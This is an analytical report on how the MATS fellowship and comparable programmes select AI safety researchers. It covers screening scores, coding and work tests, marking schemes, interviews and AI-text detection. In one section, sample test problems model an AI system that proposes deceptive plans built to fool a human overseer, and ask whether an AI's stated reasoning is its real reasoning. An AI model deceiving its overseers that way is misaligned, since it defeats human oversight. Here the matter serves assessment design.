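The gap between the strong and lean recommendations is more informative. Streams were nearly three times as likely to rank someone with a strong recommendation as someone with a lean one. A fellowship could read the applications with strong recommendations first, but it couldn't safely stop there, because fewer than half of the people streams ranked had one.

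There is also a little evidence on theory. The model advised against 11 of the 60 applicants to Demski's stream, and the stream ranked 13 applicants, none of them among those 11. A random choice of 13 would have missed all 11 about 5% of the time. So the model's advice probably reflected something that mattered to the stream, unless the advice influenced the ranking.

Studies outside AI safety suggest that automated screening can do better than this when the job is well defined. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* reports an experiment in which an organisation screened applicants for teaching jobs with GPT-4. Full automation raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, a 73% improvement. When people used the same model as an assistant, they often overrode it and results did not improve. MATS combined the two approaches. The composite, supplemented by some of the stream recommendations,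 largely decided which applicants reached the mentors, but mentors could ignore the recommendations when they drew up their lists.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports a test that is closer to fellowship screening. On more than 200 past funding applications, an AI system was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the ones the organisation had eventually funded, and it cost roughly $200 instead of $3,000. That is a good reason to replace a generalist's first read. It doesn't show that MATS should automate more of its theory selection, which depends on judging whether a definition is worth adopting, a question on which even specialists disagree.

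### The risk-ranking question

The summer 2026 form also asked applicants to order a set of AI risks. MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 against its own reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that this score predicted who would be ranked, with an AUC of 0.65 across the whole pool and 0.61 among empirical applicants who reached mentors.

| Fifth of applicants, by score | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
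| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

That is quite good for a question that takes a few minutes. Counting the kinds of AI safety activity a person had been involved in did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53, and years of involvement had an AUC of 0.60. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the risk question to the composite raised its AUC by 0.03, though an improvement that small could be noise.

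The question rewards agreement with MATS. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk will tend to produce something like the standard order, so a high score probably shows familiarity with the field. But a theory stream might also want people who have thought hard and reached an unusual view, or philosophers from outside the field who have never seen the standard arguments, and both will lose marks. The question would also become less useful if applicants learned the reference order, which they could do without thinking about risk at all. For theory applicants, it would be better to ask for a paragraph defending the top choice and mark only the reasoning, although this would take much longer.

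### Coding scores and later performance

It is easier to predict whom mentors will choose than who will do well, and the coding test is the clearest example. Applicants to the seventh, eighth and ninth MATS cohorts took the same commercial test from CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared their scores with whether they were admitted and, for those who became fellows, with mentors' ratings.

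| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentor ratings | Fellows compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Reviewers probably looked at the scores, so the admission figures are partly circular. The correlations with performance are all close to zero, and the analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still gives a coding assessment, which now takes three to five hours, to empirical applicants but not to theory applicants. The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream scored 435 out of 600 on a newer coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range, and suspected that a written answer was the main reason for the interview.

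In summer 2026, MATS advanced 14 applicants who had failed the composite screen but had coding scores in the top 10%, and mentors ranked 5 of them. The analysis calls this a clear success because mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had advanced normally. But those low scorers had an average composite of 0.06, while the strong coders averaged 2.55, which is above the average for everyone who reached mentors. The comparison therefore favored the strong coders already, and we can't tell how much their coding scores contributed.

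Using more of the application helps somewhat. The models mentioned earlier explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the same three cohorts, but these figures are inflated because MATS tested each model on the same 55 to 67 fellows used to fit it. A regression with k useless predictors and n people still explains k/(n − 1) of the variance on average. The models appear to have used five predictors for the seventh cohort and nine for the others, so useless predictors would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17%. The standard correction for this reduces the three results to about 0%, 23% and 12%.

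Most of the remaining predictive power seems to come from people reading the applications. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* looked at human reviewers' marks for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. Together, these marks explained 16% of the variance in performance in the eighth cohort and 18% in the ninth. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills at three levels explained 5% and 6%. After the same correction, the human marks explain about 12% in both cohorts and the skill counts about 1%. So far, only the human marks have a demonstrated link to performance. However, the skill counts aren't a fair test of the 2026 system, which turned its evidence into much richer marks. MATS could test that system fairly by scoring the old applications with the full rubric.

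### How much range restriction can excuse

A defender of the coding test could fairly reply that mentors rated only people who had already got in. Admission narrows the range of scores, and it also creates a trade-off between strengths, because weak coders get in only if they impress in some other way. Among fellows, weaker coders will therefore tend to be better at other things, which can make a coding test look useless even when it does predict performance.

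Suppose that, across the whole pool, coding scores are unrelated to the other evidence reviewers consider, and that this other evidence correlates at 0.4 with later performance. Reviewers add the two together, giving coding half the weight of the rest, and admit the top 10%. Coding scores would then predict admission with an AUC of about 0.74, close to what MATS observed. The table compares how strongly coding scores correlate with later performance in the whole pool and among admitted applicants.

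| Whole pool | Admitted fellows |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | +0.14 |

Pooling MATS's three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. On these assumptions, the coding test's true correlation with performance is probably below 0.1 and unlikely to be much above 0.2. If reviewers paid less attention to coding than assumed, the trade-off would be weaker and the true figure would be closer to zero. Nobody has shown that coding scores predict performance, though these results don't rule it out. A fellowship that requires applicants to take an hours-long test should have some evidence that the test works.

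MATS found that applicants with higher mathematics marks did slightly worse on the five-hour engineering test set by the Anthropic and OpenAI stream, with a correlation of −0.17. The same trade-off probably explains this, since mathematics is unlikely to make anyone a worse engineer. Some of the 87 people who took the test had probably got that far because of their mathematics, and others because of their engineering.

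Medical schools have had much the same problem, with far more data. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that train doctors as researchers and found that no applicant metric predicted performance or later careers, even when they compared the top and bottom fifths. They too could follow only applicants strong enough to be admitted. Results like these are a reason not to choose between two strong applicants on a small difference in scores, but they don't mean that a programme could ignore the scores and admit people at random.

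### Publication record

Past publications were the most consistent predictor of future ones. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, the human reviewers' mark for publication record contributed more to the predictions than any other feature in both cohorts that had such a mark. Models using all the available features predicted who would publish with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 in four cohorts. Those figures are certainly too high, because each model was again tested on the people it was fitted to, and one cohort had only 21 people.

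People who have published before are likely to publish more, partly because of ability and partly because of habit or having collaborators who finish papers. The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream had written a mathematics paper with a well-known researcher and suspected that the researcher's name had helped.

For theorists, a count of papers is a poor version of this signal. Mathematicians and philosophers tend to publish less often than machine-learning researchers, and often alone, so the same number of papers can mean different things. A rubric that scores publication record should at least compare applicants with others in their own discipline. Reading their work would be better still, and the Theory track already encourages this by asking for work its mentors can read. Spending 20 minutes on one piece by each of the 600 Theory applicants who passed the first screen would have taken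 a reader with mathematical training 200 hours, or about five weeks of full-time work.

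## Setting and marking a conceptual work test or interview

Past writing is good evidence, but many promising applicants have none, and a finished paper may owe a lot to a co-author or a year of revision. A work test sets every applicant the same problem. MATS mentors have set their own tests since at least 2022, when *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* told applicants to expect "potentially hard" questions from mentors, who included John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Selection of theory applicants still depends on tests like these, because the only test MATS now gives everyone covers numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning, which isn't much like choosing a definition.

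### Proof problems

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that applicants for its theoretical research jobs first take a three-hour test of mathematics and computer science puzzles at home, then have a half-hour non-technical call and a day of on-site interviews. In a reply under *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers* (2023), ARC described the puzzles as generally easier than olympiad problems. It added that it really wants research ability, which is different from solving self-contained problems against the clock and is "unfortunately very hard" to assess.

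Kosoy, who is trying to build a mathematical theory of rational agents with limited computing power, gives people longer. Kosoy (2025), in *Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, planned to send applicants several problems in early April and collect the answers by 1 May, for two to four places. Applicants also needed to have proved non-trivial theorems of their own. (The programme didn't run, for lack of funding.)

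An invented problem shows what this format can and can't test:

> An AI system proposes several plans. A human overseer gives each plan a score, which is its true value plus an error, and picks the plan with the highest score. Whatever the true values are, each error averages zero. Show that the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

The chosen plan scored at least as high as the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large. The truly best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

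A marker can check the answer in a minute, and two markers will rarely disagree about it. The problem tests whether the applicant can find the useful comparison and write a valid argument. But whoever wrote the problem had already made the interesting decisions, such as treating an overseer's mistakes as random errors. An applicant could get full marks without noticing that these were decisions.

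Marking only for validity also gives a tedious proof the same mark as an illuminating one. One reader of an earlier set of Kosoy's problems thought that two of them could be solved with tedious proofs that offered little general insight. A mentor who cares about the difference could ask for an extra paragraph on which assumption matters most to the proof.

### Open questions to formalise

MATS's *Agent Foundations* says that ideal candidates for Kosoy's stream have experience of making vague mathematical ideas rigorous. ARC's *Early 2022 hiring round* asked for similar experience in designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts, and the hiring process began with a two-hour remote interview.

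The direct way to test this ability is to give applicants the vague question and leave the formalising to them. The overseer problem might then look like this:

> A human overseer approves whichever of an AI system's plans looks best. When does it become dangerous to let the system propose more plans? Make the question precise and establish something about your version. You have two hours and two pages.

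A weak answer defines U as a plan's true value and U′ as the overseer's estimate, declares the system unsafe whenever the two differ, and recommends better oversight. The symbols add nothing to the argument. Every overseer is sometimes wrong, so by this criterion every system is unsafe, regardless of the number of plans.

In a competent answer, the candidate assumes that true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. They prove that, on average, half of a plan's lead in score is real. The highest-scoring of ten plans then has an average true value of 1.09, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an average of 1.77, so considering more plans always helps, although the top score also becomes more exaggerated. The math is correct, but the reassuring conclusion depends on the assumptions about errors, which the candidate never questions.

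A strong answer notices that some plans may look good because someone designed them to. Suppose each plan has a 1% chance of being a trick, which is worth −1 and which the overseer always scores above any honest plan. Honest plans are equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and the overseer scores them correctly. With n plans, the chance that none is a trick is 0.99ⁿ, and the best of n honest plans is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so

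expected value = 0.99ⁿ × n/(n + 1) − (1 − 0.99ⁿ).

This is 0.49 for a single plan and rises to 0.75 for six, then falls. With 28 plans the overseer does slightly worse than with one, and with 69 or more it would be better to approve nothing. This happens because each extra honest plan adds less, while the chance of at least one trick keeps rising towards certainty. The applicant then points out a weakness in the model. A system trying to mislead the overseer could include a trick every time, and the number of plans would then hardly matter.

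To mark these answers, we can adapt the scheme that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They mark critiques of short arguments from 0 to 1 on several scales, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much the argument would be weakened if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product measures how far the critique refutes the whole argument. The marker then adjusts this product for insight, clarity and errors to reach the overall mark.

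For a formalisation task, the equivalents are how much of the original question the formal version captures and how much the applicant establishes about that version.

| | Weak | Competent | Strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Captures the question | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Establishes a result | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Adjustment for insight and clarity | 0 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
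| Final mark | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

Multiplying the two scores, as in Demski's formula for fit, favours answers that do well on both. Adding them would give half marks to a perfect theorem about something irrelevant.

Markers will disagree mostly about the first row. A marker who thinks honest mistakes are the main danger might give the competent answer 0.7 for capturing the question. The programme could prevent this by stating in the scheme that good answers must allow for deception, but then it would penalise an applicant who found a better formalisation that nobody had thought of. Showing markers a few sample answers with agreed marks is probably safer.

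The format has other limits. The exaggeration of top scores is well known in statistics, so a well-read applicant could reproduce an analysis that someone else would have to invent. A two-hour test can't show whether an applicant will stay with a problem after three failed definitions. Because the mentor chose the question, the test also doesn't show whether an applicant can find one worth asking.

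### Critiques of an argument

MATS's *Deceptive Alignment* gives the questions for an earlier stream run by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. Applicants had to write two answers of 250–1,000 words. First, they summarised the most important arguments in "Risks from Learned Optimization", a paper Hubinger co-wrote, without using any of its special terms. Then they chose one of three prompts:

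- which argument in the paper is most likely to be wrong
- whether most of the existential risk from AI comes from "inner alignment" (whether a trained system ends up with the goal its developers trained it on), from "outer alignment" (whether that goal was the right one), or from neither
- one way to set up a training process that would reduce inner alignment problems.

There was also an optional problem on deceptive alignment, which applicants were told to try only if they enjoyed a challenge.

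The ban on special terms is a good idea because people can learn to use a field's vocabulary fluently without understanding much, and the ban makes them explain what the words mean. Asking for the argument most likely to be wrong also tests judgement, since an applicant can choose a side remark or something the whole paper depends on. But some people are very good at finding faults and rarely have an idea of their own. Only the third prompt asks for one, and applicants could avoid giving one.

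It also helps if at least one marker has no stake in the paper. An author has usually heard the common objections and may undervalue them, or overvalue one they privately share.

Marking critiques is harder than it looks because a mistaken critique can sound right. One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports what somebody believes, and three expert markers gave the critique overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05. According to another critique, the "ought" is in the second premise, because anyone who calls all of her beliefs true is endorsing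 her moral beliefs too. The same markers gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the bad critique a score of 0.9. A tired human marker could easily make the same mistake, so markers should work out their own answer before reading anyone else's.

### The MATS research-taste test

MATS has data on a similar task, critiquing a research direction. In summer 2026, many of its empirical streams asked applicants to take a two-part research-taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario about nanobots. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people who took it.

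| Tier | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 6 (12%) |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 3 (12%) |

The work test score predicted who would be ranked with an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69), compared with 0.62 for the composite score among the same people. The test predicted best for very high and very low scorers. Two-thirds of applicants landed in the middle two tiers, where the chances of being ranked were 28% and 21%, so for most people the result didn't change the estimated chance of being ranked much. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives average scores of 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the rest, with a lot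 of overlap.

Excluding the 24 flagged applicants, who had high scores but were rarely ranked, would raise the AUC slightly, probably to about 0.66 based on the table.

The test and the composite were almost uncorrelated (Spearman 0.03), so the two together should predict better than either alone. If each has an AUC of about 0.63 and they are independent, the best combination should reach about 0.68. MATS concludes that the test doesn't add dramatic value because its AUC is no better than the composite's, but that comparison doesn't measure what the test adds when the two are combined.

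MATS also warns that the test's AUC is too high because the people who took it had higher average composites than those who didn't (2.68 against 2.25). This is probably wrong. The AUC only compares test-takers with one another, and their test scores hardly depended on their composites, so selection on the composite shouldn't have changed the AUC much.

A bigger problem is that mentors seem to have seen the scores. MATS says that streams "looked past the score" when there was evidence of cheating, which they could only do if they knew the score. If so, part of the AUC just reflects mentors using a test they had asked for. Nobody has yet published a study comparing these scores with fellows' later research, and the analysis reports no central test for theory applicants.

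The two parts of the test had a correlation of 0.64, which is the best evidence that the test measures anything consistently. MATS also takes this as a sign that the parts are redundant, and suggests cutting the test to one part. If we treat the parts as two versions of the same test, the formula used earlier for several experts gives the whole test a reliability of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for one part. Dropping a part would then weaken the test's correlation with anything else by about a tenth. But Part 1 alone had the same AUC as the whole test, so MATS may well be right that the second part isn't worth applicants' time.

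MATS also had a written test for policy applicants, which is closer to essay questions like Hubinger's. According to the commentary, ranked applicants had visibly higher scores, but the table shows an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5 for both groups. Only 16 of the 82 people who took the test were ranked, so the result is weak evidence about whether such tests can work, but so far there is no evidence that this one does.

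### How closely markers agree

Cooper and colleagues ran the most useful test of marker agreement for this kind of work. Four people marked 52 critiques, and two others marked some of them. They first worked separately, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their marks. They were told to change a mark only for reasons to do with the critique itself.

On a 0-to-1 measure combining the different scales, each person's first marks were on average 0.08–0.13 from the group's final average. After discussion, the distance fell to 0.06–0.07. In one case the markers agreed closely on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was true, which supports Carlsmith's observation about philosophers.

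Most of the large disagreements came from reading a text differently, or from different ideas about how much detail a critique needs. Marks between about 0.2 and 0.8 were harder to decide than marks near the ends of the scale. Only three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the argument that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The four overall marks were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70, because the markers couldn't agree on whether someone who proposed the policy would already have taken this objection into account. Markers will have the same trouble with applicants' essays, but should have less of it if the task supplies more background.

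Few fellowships can spend eight hours discussing 52 answers, but rereading marks takes little time. Cooper's first marks were 0.12 from the final average, and rereading them before any discussion reduced the gap to 0.08. Cooper could also see marks from language models while rereading, but thought they helped relatively little. A sensible routine would be for two people to mark each answer separately, reread their own marks a day later, and discuss only the answers on which they still differ by more than 0.3. A short argument and critique took 5–15 minutes to mark. At 15 minutes each, two marks for all 229 Theory applicants who reached mentors in summer 2026 would take about 115 hours.

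By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test how well language models mark arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is the correlation between its overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' marks contain noise, even perfect marks would score only about 85. A correlation of 0.85 implies a reliability of 0.85², or about 0.72, well above the 0.4 assumed earlier for experts judging whether a framing is worth adopting.

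A fellowship shouldn't expect reliability this high. These markers worked together and used a detailed rubric that they knew well. The dataset also includes many weak critiques written by language models, which raise reliability because markers easily agree on very weak answers. Shortlisting has the opposite effect because it narrows the range of quality. If it halved the variance in the true quality of answers and left the noise unchanged, a reliability of 0.72 would fall to 0.56, and it would take two markers per answer to get back to 0.72.

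Language models are more useful for identifying weak answers than for choosing among strong ones. In August 2026 the best models still had much room for improvement. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that extra training made a model better at marking critiques, but mostly at identifying poor ones. A model trained this way might help find answers that need only a quick human check, but letting it choose among the ten best would be much riskier.

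Instead of giving absolute marks, markers can also say which of two answers is better. Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, tested this with novices and experts, using written arguments about problems with known solutions. Comparisons suit admissions because a mentor with three places needs only a ranking. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, but a marker who slots each new answer into an ordered list needs at most 69 comparisons.

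### Interviews for generating ideas

MATS says that most streams hold interviews at the final stage. One applicant for the summer 2024 programme was invited to interview with twelve mentors and accepted by five. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Mentors most often asked for ideas about a question they were about to research, then asked follow-up questions that pushed the applicant to make the ideas more concrete. None of them asked for a formula or for a story about overcoming a challenge. The applicant concluded that practising coming up with ideas would have been better than reading each mentor's papers so closely.

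An interview can test how a person responds to an objection, which an essay can't. In conceptual research, most first ideas fail. A good researcher will often see why an idea failed and keep the part that still works, while a weaker one may defend the whole idea or drop it at the first difficulty. An interviewer can see this within half an hour. But interviews favour people who talk quickly and confidently, and many good theorists do their best thinking slowly and alone. Most of the people MATS interviewed about Connectors thought it took weeks of conversation to recognise one.

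Mentors run these conversations very differently. Some of the twelve just offered to answer questions. In 2025, MATS told applicants that the later assessments were not standardised between streams. One current Theory stream has no required qualifications and, according to MATS, is meant for people capable of "very clear and curious thinking", however they choose to demonstrate it. This is welcoming to unusual applicants but makes applicants hard to compare.

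Research on hiring suggests that it is worth using structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers against a set guide. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined decades of studies of how well selection methods predict job performance. They argue that earlier reviews scaled up the observed correlations too far when allowing for range restriction. Most of the revised estimates are 0.10–0.20 lower. Structured interviews now have the highest estimate, at 0.42, compared with 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

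Suppose a programme admitted the top tenth of applicants on one of these measures alone. If the measure had a validity of 0.42, their later performance would average 0.74 standard deviations above that of the whole pool. The gain would be 0.58 standard deviations with a validity of 0.33, and 0.33 standard deviations with a validity of 0.19. These gains are useful, but each method would still lead to many wrong decisions about individual applicants. Some psychologists think the revision corrects too little, at least for tests of general mental ability, so the true validities could be higher.

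The figures come from ordinary jobs, and conceptual research may be harder to predict. A work sample for a routine job can be almost identical to a day of that job, but two hours on someone else's question covers much less of what a theorist does in ten weeks. So 0.33 is probably optimistic for a theory stream. The advantage of structured interviews over unstructured ones seems more likely to carry over, because it comes largely from treating candidates alike.

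In a structured version of the ideas interview, the interviewer might ask every applicant how a developer could tell whether an AI system's written reasoning is the reasoning it really used. After five minutes alone, the applicant proposes some approaches. The interviewer then asks which one they would drop first, and what would change if the system had read about the test. The interviewer gives one mark for the original ideas and another for how the applicant improved them, and writes both down before talking to anyone else. The question should change from round to round, since applicants talk to one another.

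### The Yale fellowship

The best-known evidence against selection interviews in this community comes from a Yale student group that ran a reading and discussion fellowship on effective altruism. The group had recommended being selective, but then noticed that several people who had barely got in became some of its most active members. Interviewers had marked each applicant from 1 to 5 on several qualities and added up the marks. The organisers compared these totals with how involved each fellow later became, from dropping out of the fellowship to becoming president of the group.

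| Cohort | People interviewed | Spearman correlation | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2019 | 22 | −0.23 | −0.75 to 0.50 |
| Autumn 2019 | 30 | 0.10 | −0.37 to 0.69 |
| Spring 2020 | 22 | 0.01 | −0.67 to 0.66 |
| Summer 2020 | 40 | −0.07 | −0.60 to 0.51 |

The organisers concluded that their scores had not predicted what they were meant to, and decided to accept everyone above a basic standard if they had room.

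Several readers objected that this was range restriction, since the group had followed only the roughly 15 people it admitted each time. The organisers answered that they had admitted most interviewees in the spring cohorts, so the range was much less restricted there. They also couldn't follow the people they had rejected, hardly any of whom had ever got involved with the group.

The Yale results are limited evidence about the interviews, because admitting only the top scorers lowers the correlation among fellows. If the interviews were as good as the best method in Sackett and colleagues' review, with a true correlation of 0.42, admitting the top 15 of 22 would cut the correlation among fellows to about 0.30, and admitting the top 15 of 40 would cut it to about 0.25. Pooling the four cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.30.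 This is some evidence against the interviews being that good, but it doesn't rule it out, and a true correlation of 0.2 would easily fit the results.

Engagement with a student group is also very different from research. Running the group counted as the highest form of engagement, so a fellow who left to do excellent work elsewhere could rank near the bottom. The organisers had a better argument: interviews took a lot of their time, they had enough volunteers for up to 30 fellows, and two years of data had given them no sign that the scores helped. A group in that position can reasonably stop using interview scores to choose people, but MATS has about 18 applicants for every place and needs some way to choose among them.

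## Testing applicants who can use AI

Take-home tasks used to work because people who couldn't prove a theorem couldn't hand in a proof, but with AI they now often can. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Applicants don't have that model, but they don't need it for the far easier problems that fellowships set.

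Suppose 100 people take a proof test at home, and 10 of them are strong theorists. Working alone, 80% of the strong theorists and 10% of the others pass, so 8 of the 17 people who pass are strong. Now suppose that 30% of each group hand in a proof written by an AI model, which always passes. About 42 people pass, and only about 9 of them are strong. The chance that someone who passes is strong has fallen from nearly half to about one in five. Stricter marking doesn't help if the model's proof is among the best.

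Essays have the same problem. In MATS's research-taste test, the 24 people labelled as having cheated with AI scored about as well on average as the top tier. Some of the 24 might have done well without help, but probably not all. Some of the 55 people in the top tier may also have used AI without getting caught.

Online job markets show what happens when AI makes good applications easy to write. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that employers on Freelancer.com were willing to pay much more for workers who customised their applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after an AI tool for writing cover letters was introduced, the correlation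 between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% and employers gave more weight to work histories. If theory mentors react in the same way, they will rely more on publications, which will disadvantage the unknown applicants whom work tests are supposed to find.

### What MATS's detector found

When choosing its summer 2026 fellows, MATS ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants with any checked text (37%) had at least one answer flagged as AI-written.

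Pangram flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions and over a third of those to the empirical ones, but only 7% of submissions for one writing sample and 12% for the other. MATS gives no figures for theory questions. The low rates for writing samples are mildly encouraging for the Theory track, which asks for existing work, though fewer than 400 people had a sample checked.

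Applicants whose answers Pangram flagged did somewhat worse. On the question with the most answers checked, which asked applicants to explain their top three choices, mentors ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants who were flagged and 9.7% of the 1,546 who weren't. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 7 percentage points).

In its overview of the analyses, MATS treats this as an implicit penalty for using AI. In the detailed analysis, MATS says more carefully that the data can't distinguish a penalty from weaker answers, which seems right. Flagged applicants also had lower composite scores (1.47 on average, compared with 1.69), so they may have had less research experience to begin with. The link between flags and rankings was also slightly weaker among the empirical applicants who reached mentors (an AUC of 0.55, compared with 0.57 in the whole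 pool). To find out whether there is a penalty, MATS could show mentors the flags for a random half of applicants. If flagged applicants did equally badly when mentors couldn't see the flag, the flag wouldn't be the cause, although mentors might still recognise and dislike AI prose.

The cheating label is better evidence of a penalty. Mentors ranked 3 of the 24 applicants with this label, but would have ranked about 11 at the top tier's rate. These applicants' test scores were too high for weak answers to explain the gap. But the rest of their applications may have been weaker, and MATS doesn't report their composite scores.

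How much to trust the flags depends on how often Pangram mistakes human writing for AI writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a recent version flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period used to measure false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also found few false alarms in essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, but many more when the researchers counted "mixed" labels as AI use.

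MATS checked about 5,000 answers, and Pangram flagged roughly 1,400 of them. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers, at most 50 of the flags would be mistakes. So the 37% figure is probably about right for the pool, at least if Pangram works as well on application answers as on web pages and essays. But 50 mistakes would be a lot if each one could get an applicant rejected.

Those mistakes might also fall mainly on certain people. Detectors are less reliable on short texts, and Turnitin, which sells a rival detector, reported that its tool wrongly flagged non-native English speakers significantly more often than native speakers, but only in texts under 300 words. MATS's long-form answers can now be as short as 200 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) also points out that an accusation based on an AI detector is hard to rebut because,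 unlike with a plagiarism checker, there is no copied source to examine.

MATS was particularly concerned about non-native speakers who write their own answer and then ask ChatGPT or Grammarly to edit it. Flagging such an answer is a mistake if the rules allow AI editing. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells job applicants to write a first draft themselves and then use Claude to refine it, so the flag would be a false alarm under those rules. MATS forbids applicants to use language models to "write" any part of the application, but it is unclear whether editing counts as writing.

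### Banning AI, or allowing it and setting harder tasks

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the programme monitors for language model use and may disqualify people for it, unless a form or work test allows it. Anthropic likewise forbids AI in take-home tests and live interviews unless it tells candidates otherwise.

A ban on AI use is easy to introduce and makes the rules clear, but detectors can check only the wording of an answer. An applicant can ask a model which definition to adopt, understand the answer and write it up by hand, and Pangram will classify the text as human-written. In a conceptual test, the choice of definition is much of what the mentor wants to assess. A ban therefore catches careless cheats but puts honest applicants at a disadvantage to careful cheats.

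Neel Nanda's MATS stream, which does empirical work, has taken the opposite approach. For the round that closed in August 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice, and Nanda strongly recommended using language models. The aim was to see how well they would do research with the tools they would actually use. Applicants were still responsible for the quality of their work, and Nanda warned that write-ups that read like careless AI output would be rejected.

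If applicants can use AI, the task has to be hard enough that the model can't do it alone. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes trying to keep a hiring test at Anthropic hard enough as models improved. Since early 2024, over 1,000 candidates for a performance engineering team have taken a test in which they could use AI to make code run faster on a simulated chip.

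In 2025, Claude Opus 4 beat almost every human within the four-hour limit. Hume started a new version of the test at the point where the model began to struggle, and cut the limit to two hours. This worked for several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour and matched the best human score by the two-hour limit.

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still mattered on the job, so they should have a way to stand out while using AI. Others wanted to require candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But candidates spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so their best strategy might have been to watch Claude work.

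Hume first tried a harder problem based on real work, but Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers had already written about similar problems. Hume then switched to unusual programming puzzles that permit only a few instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first one Hume tried, and early candidates' scores matched the quality of their past work well. However, the puzzles look much less like the job. Stronger models have also come out since that account appeared in January 2026, and they may be able to solve the puzzles.

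Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for researchers, calls this the "treadmill problem". Its *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* reports that Opus 4.5 more or less solved the company's new take-home challenge at the first attempt. Elicit now prefers interviews that depend on prioritisation, taste and communication. In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, gave up coding interviews. TechRadar's *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* quotes him as saying he has not yet found a replacement. His decision applies only to one team.

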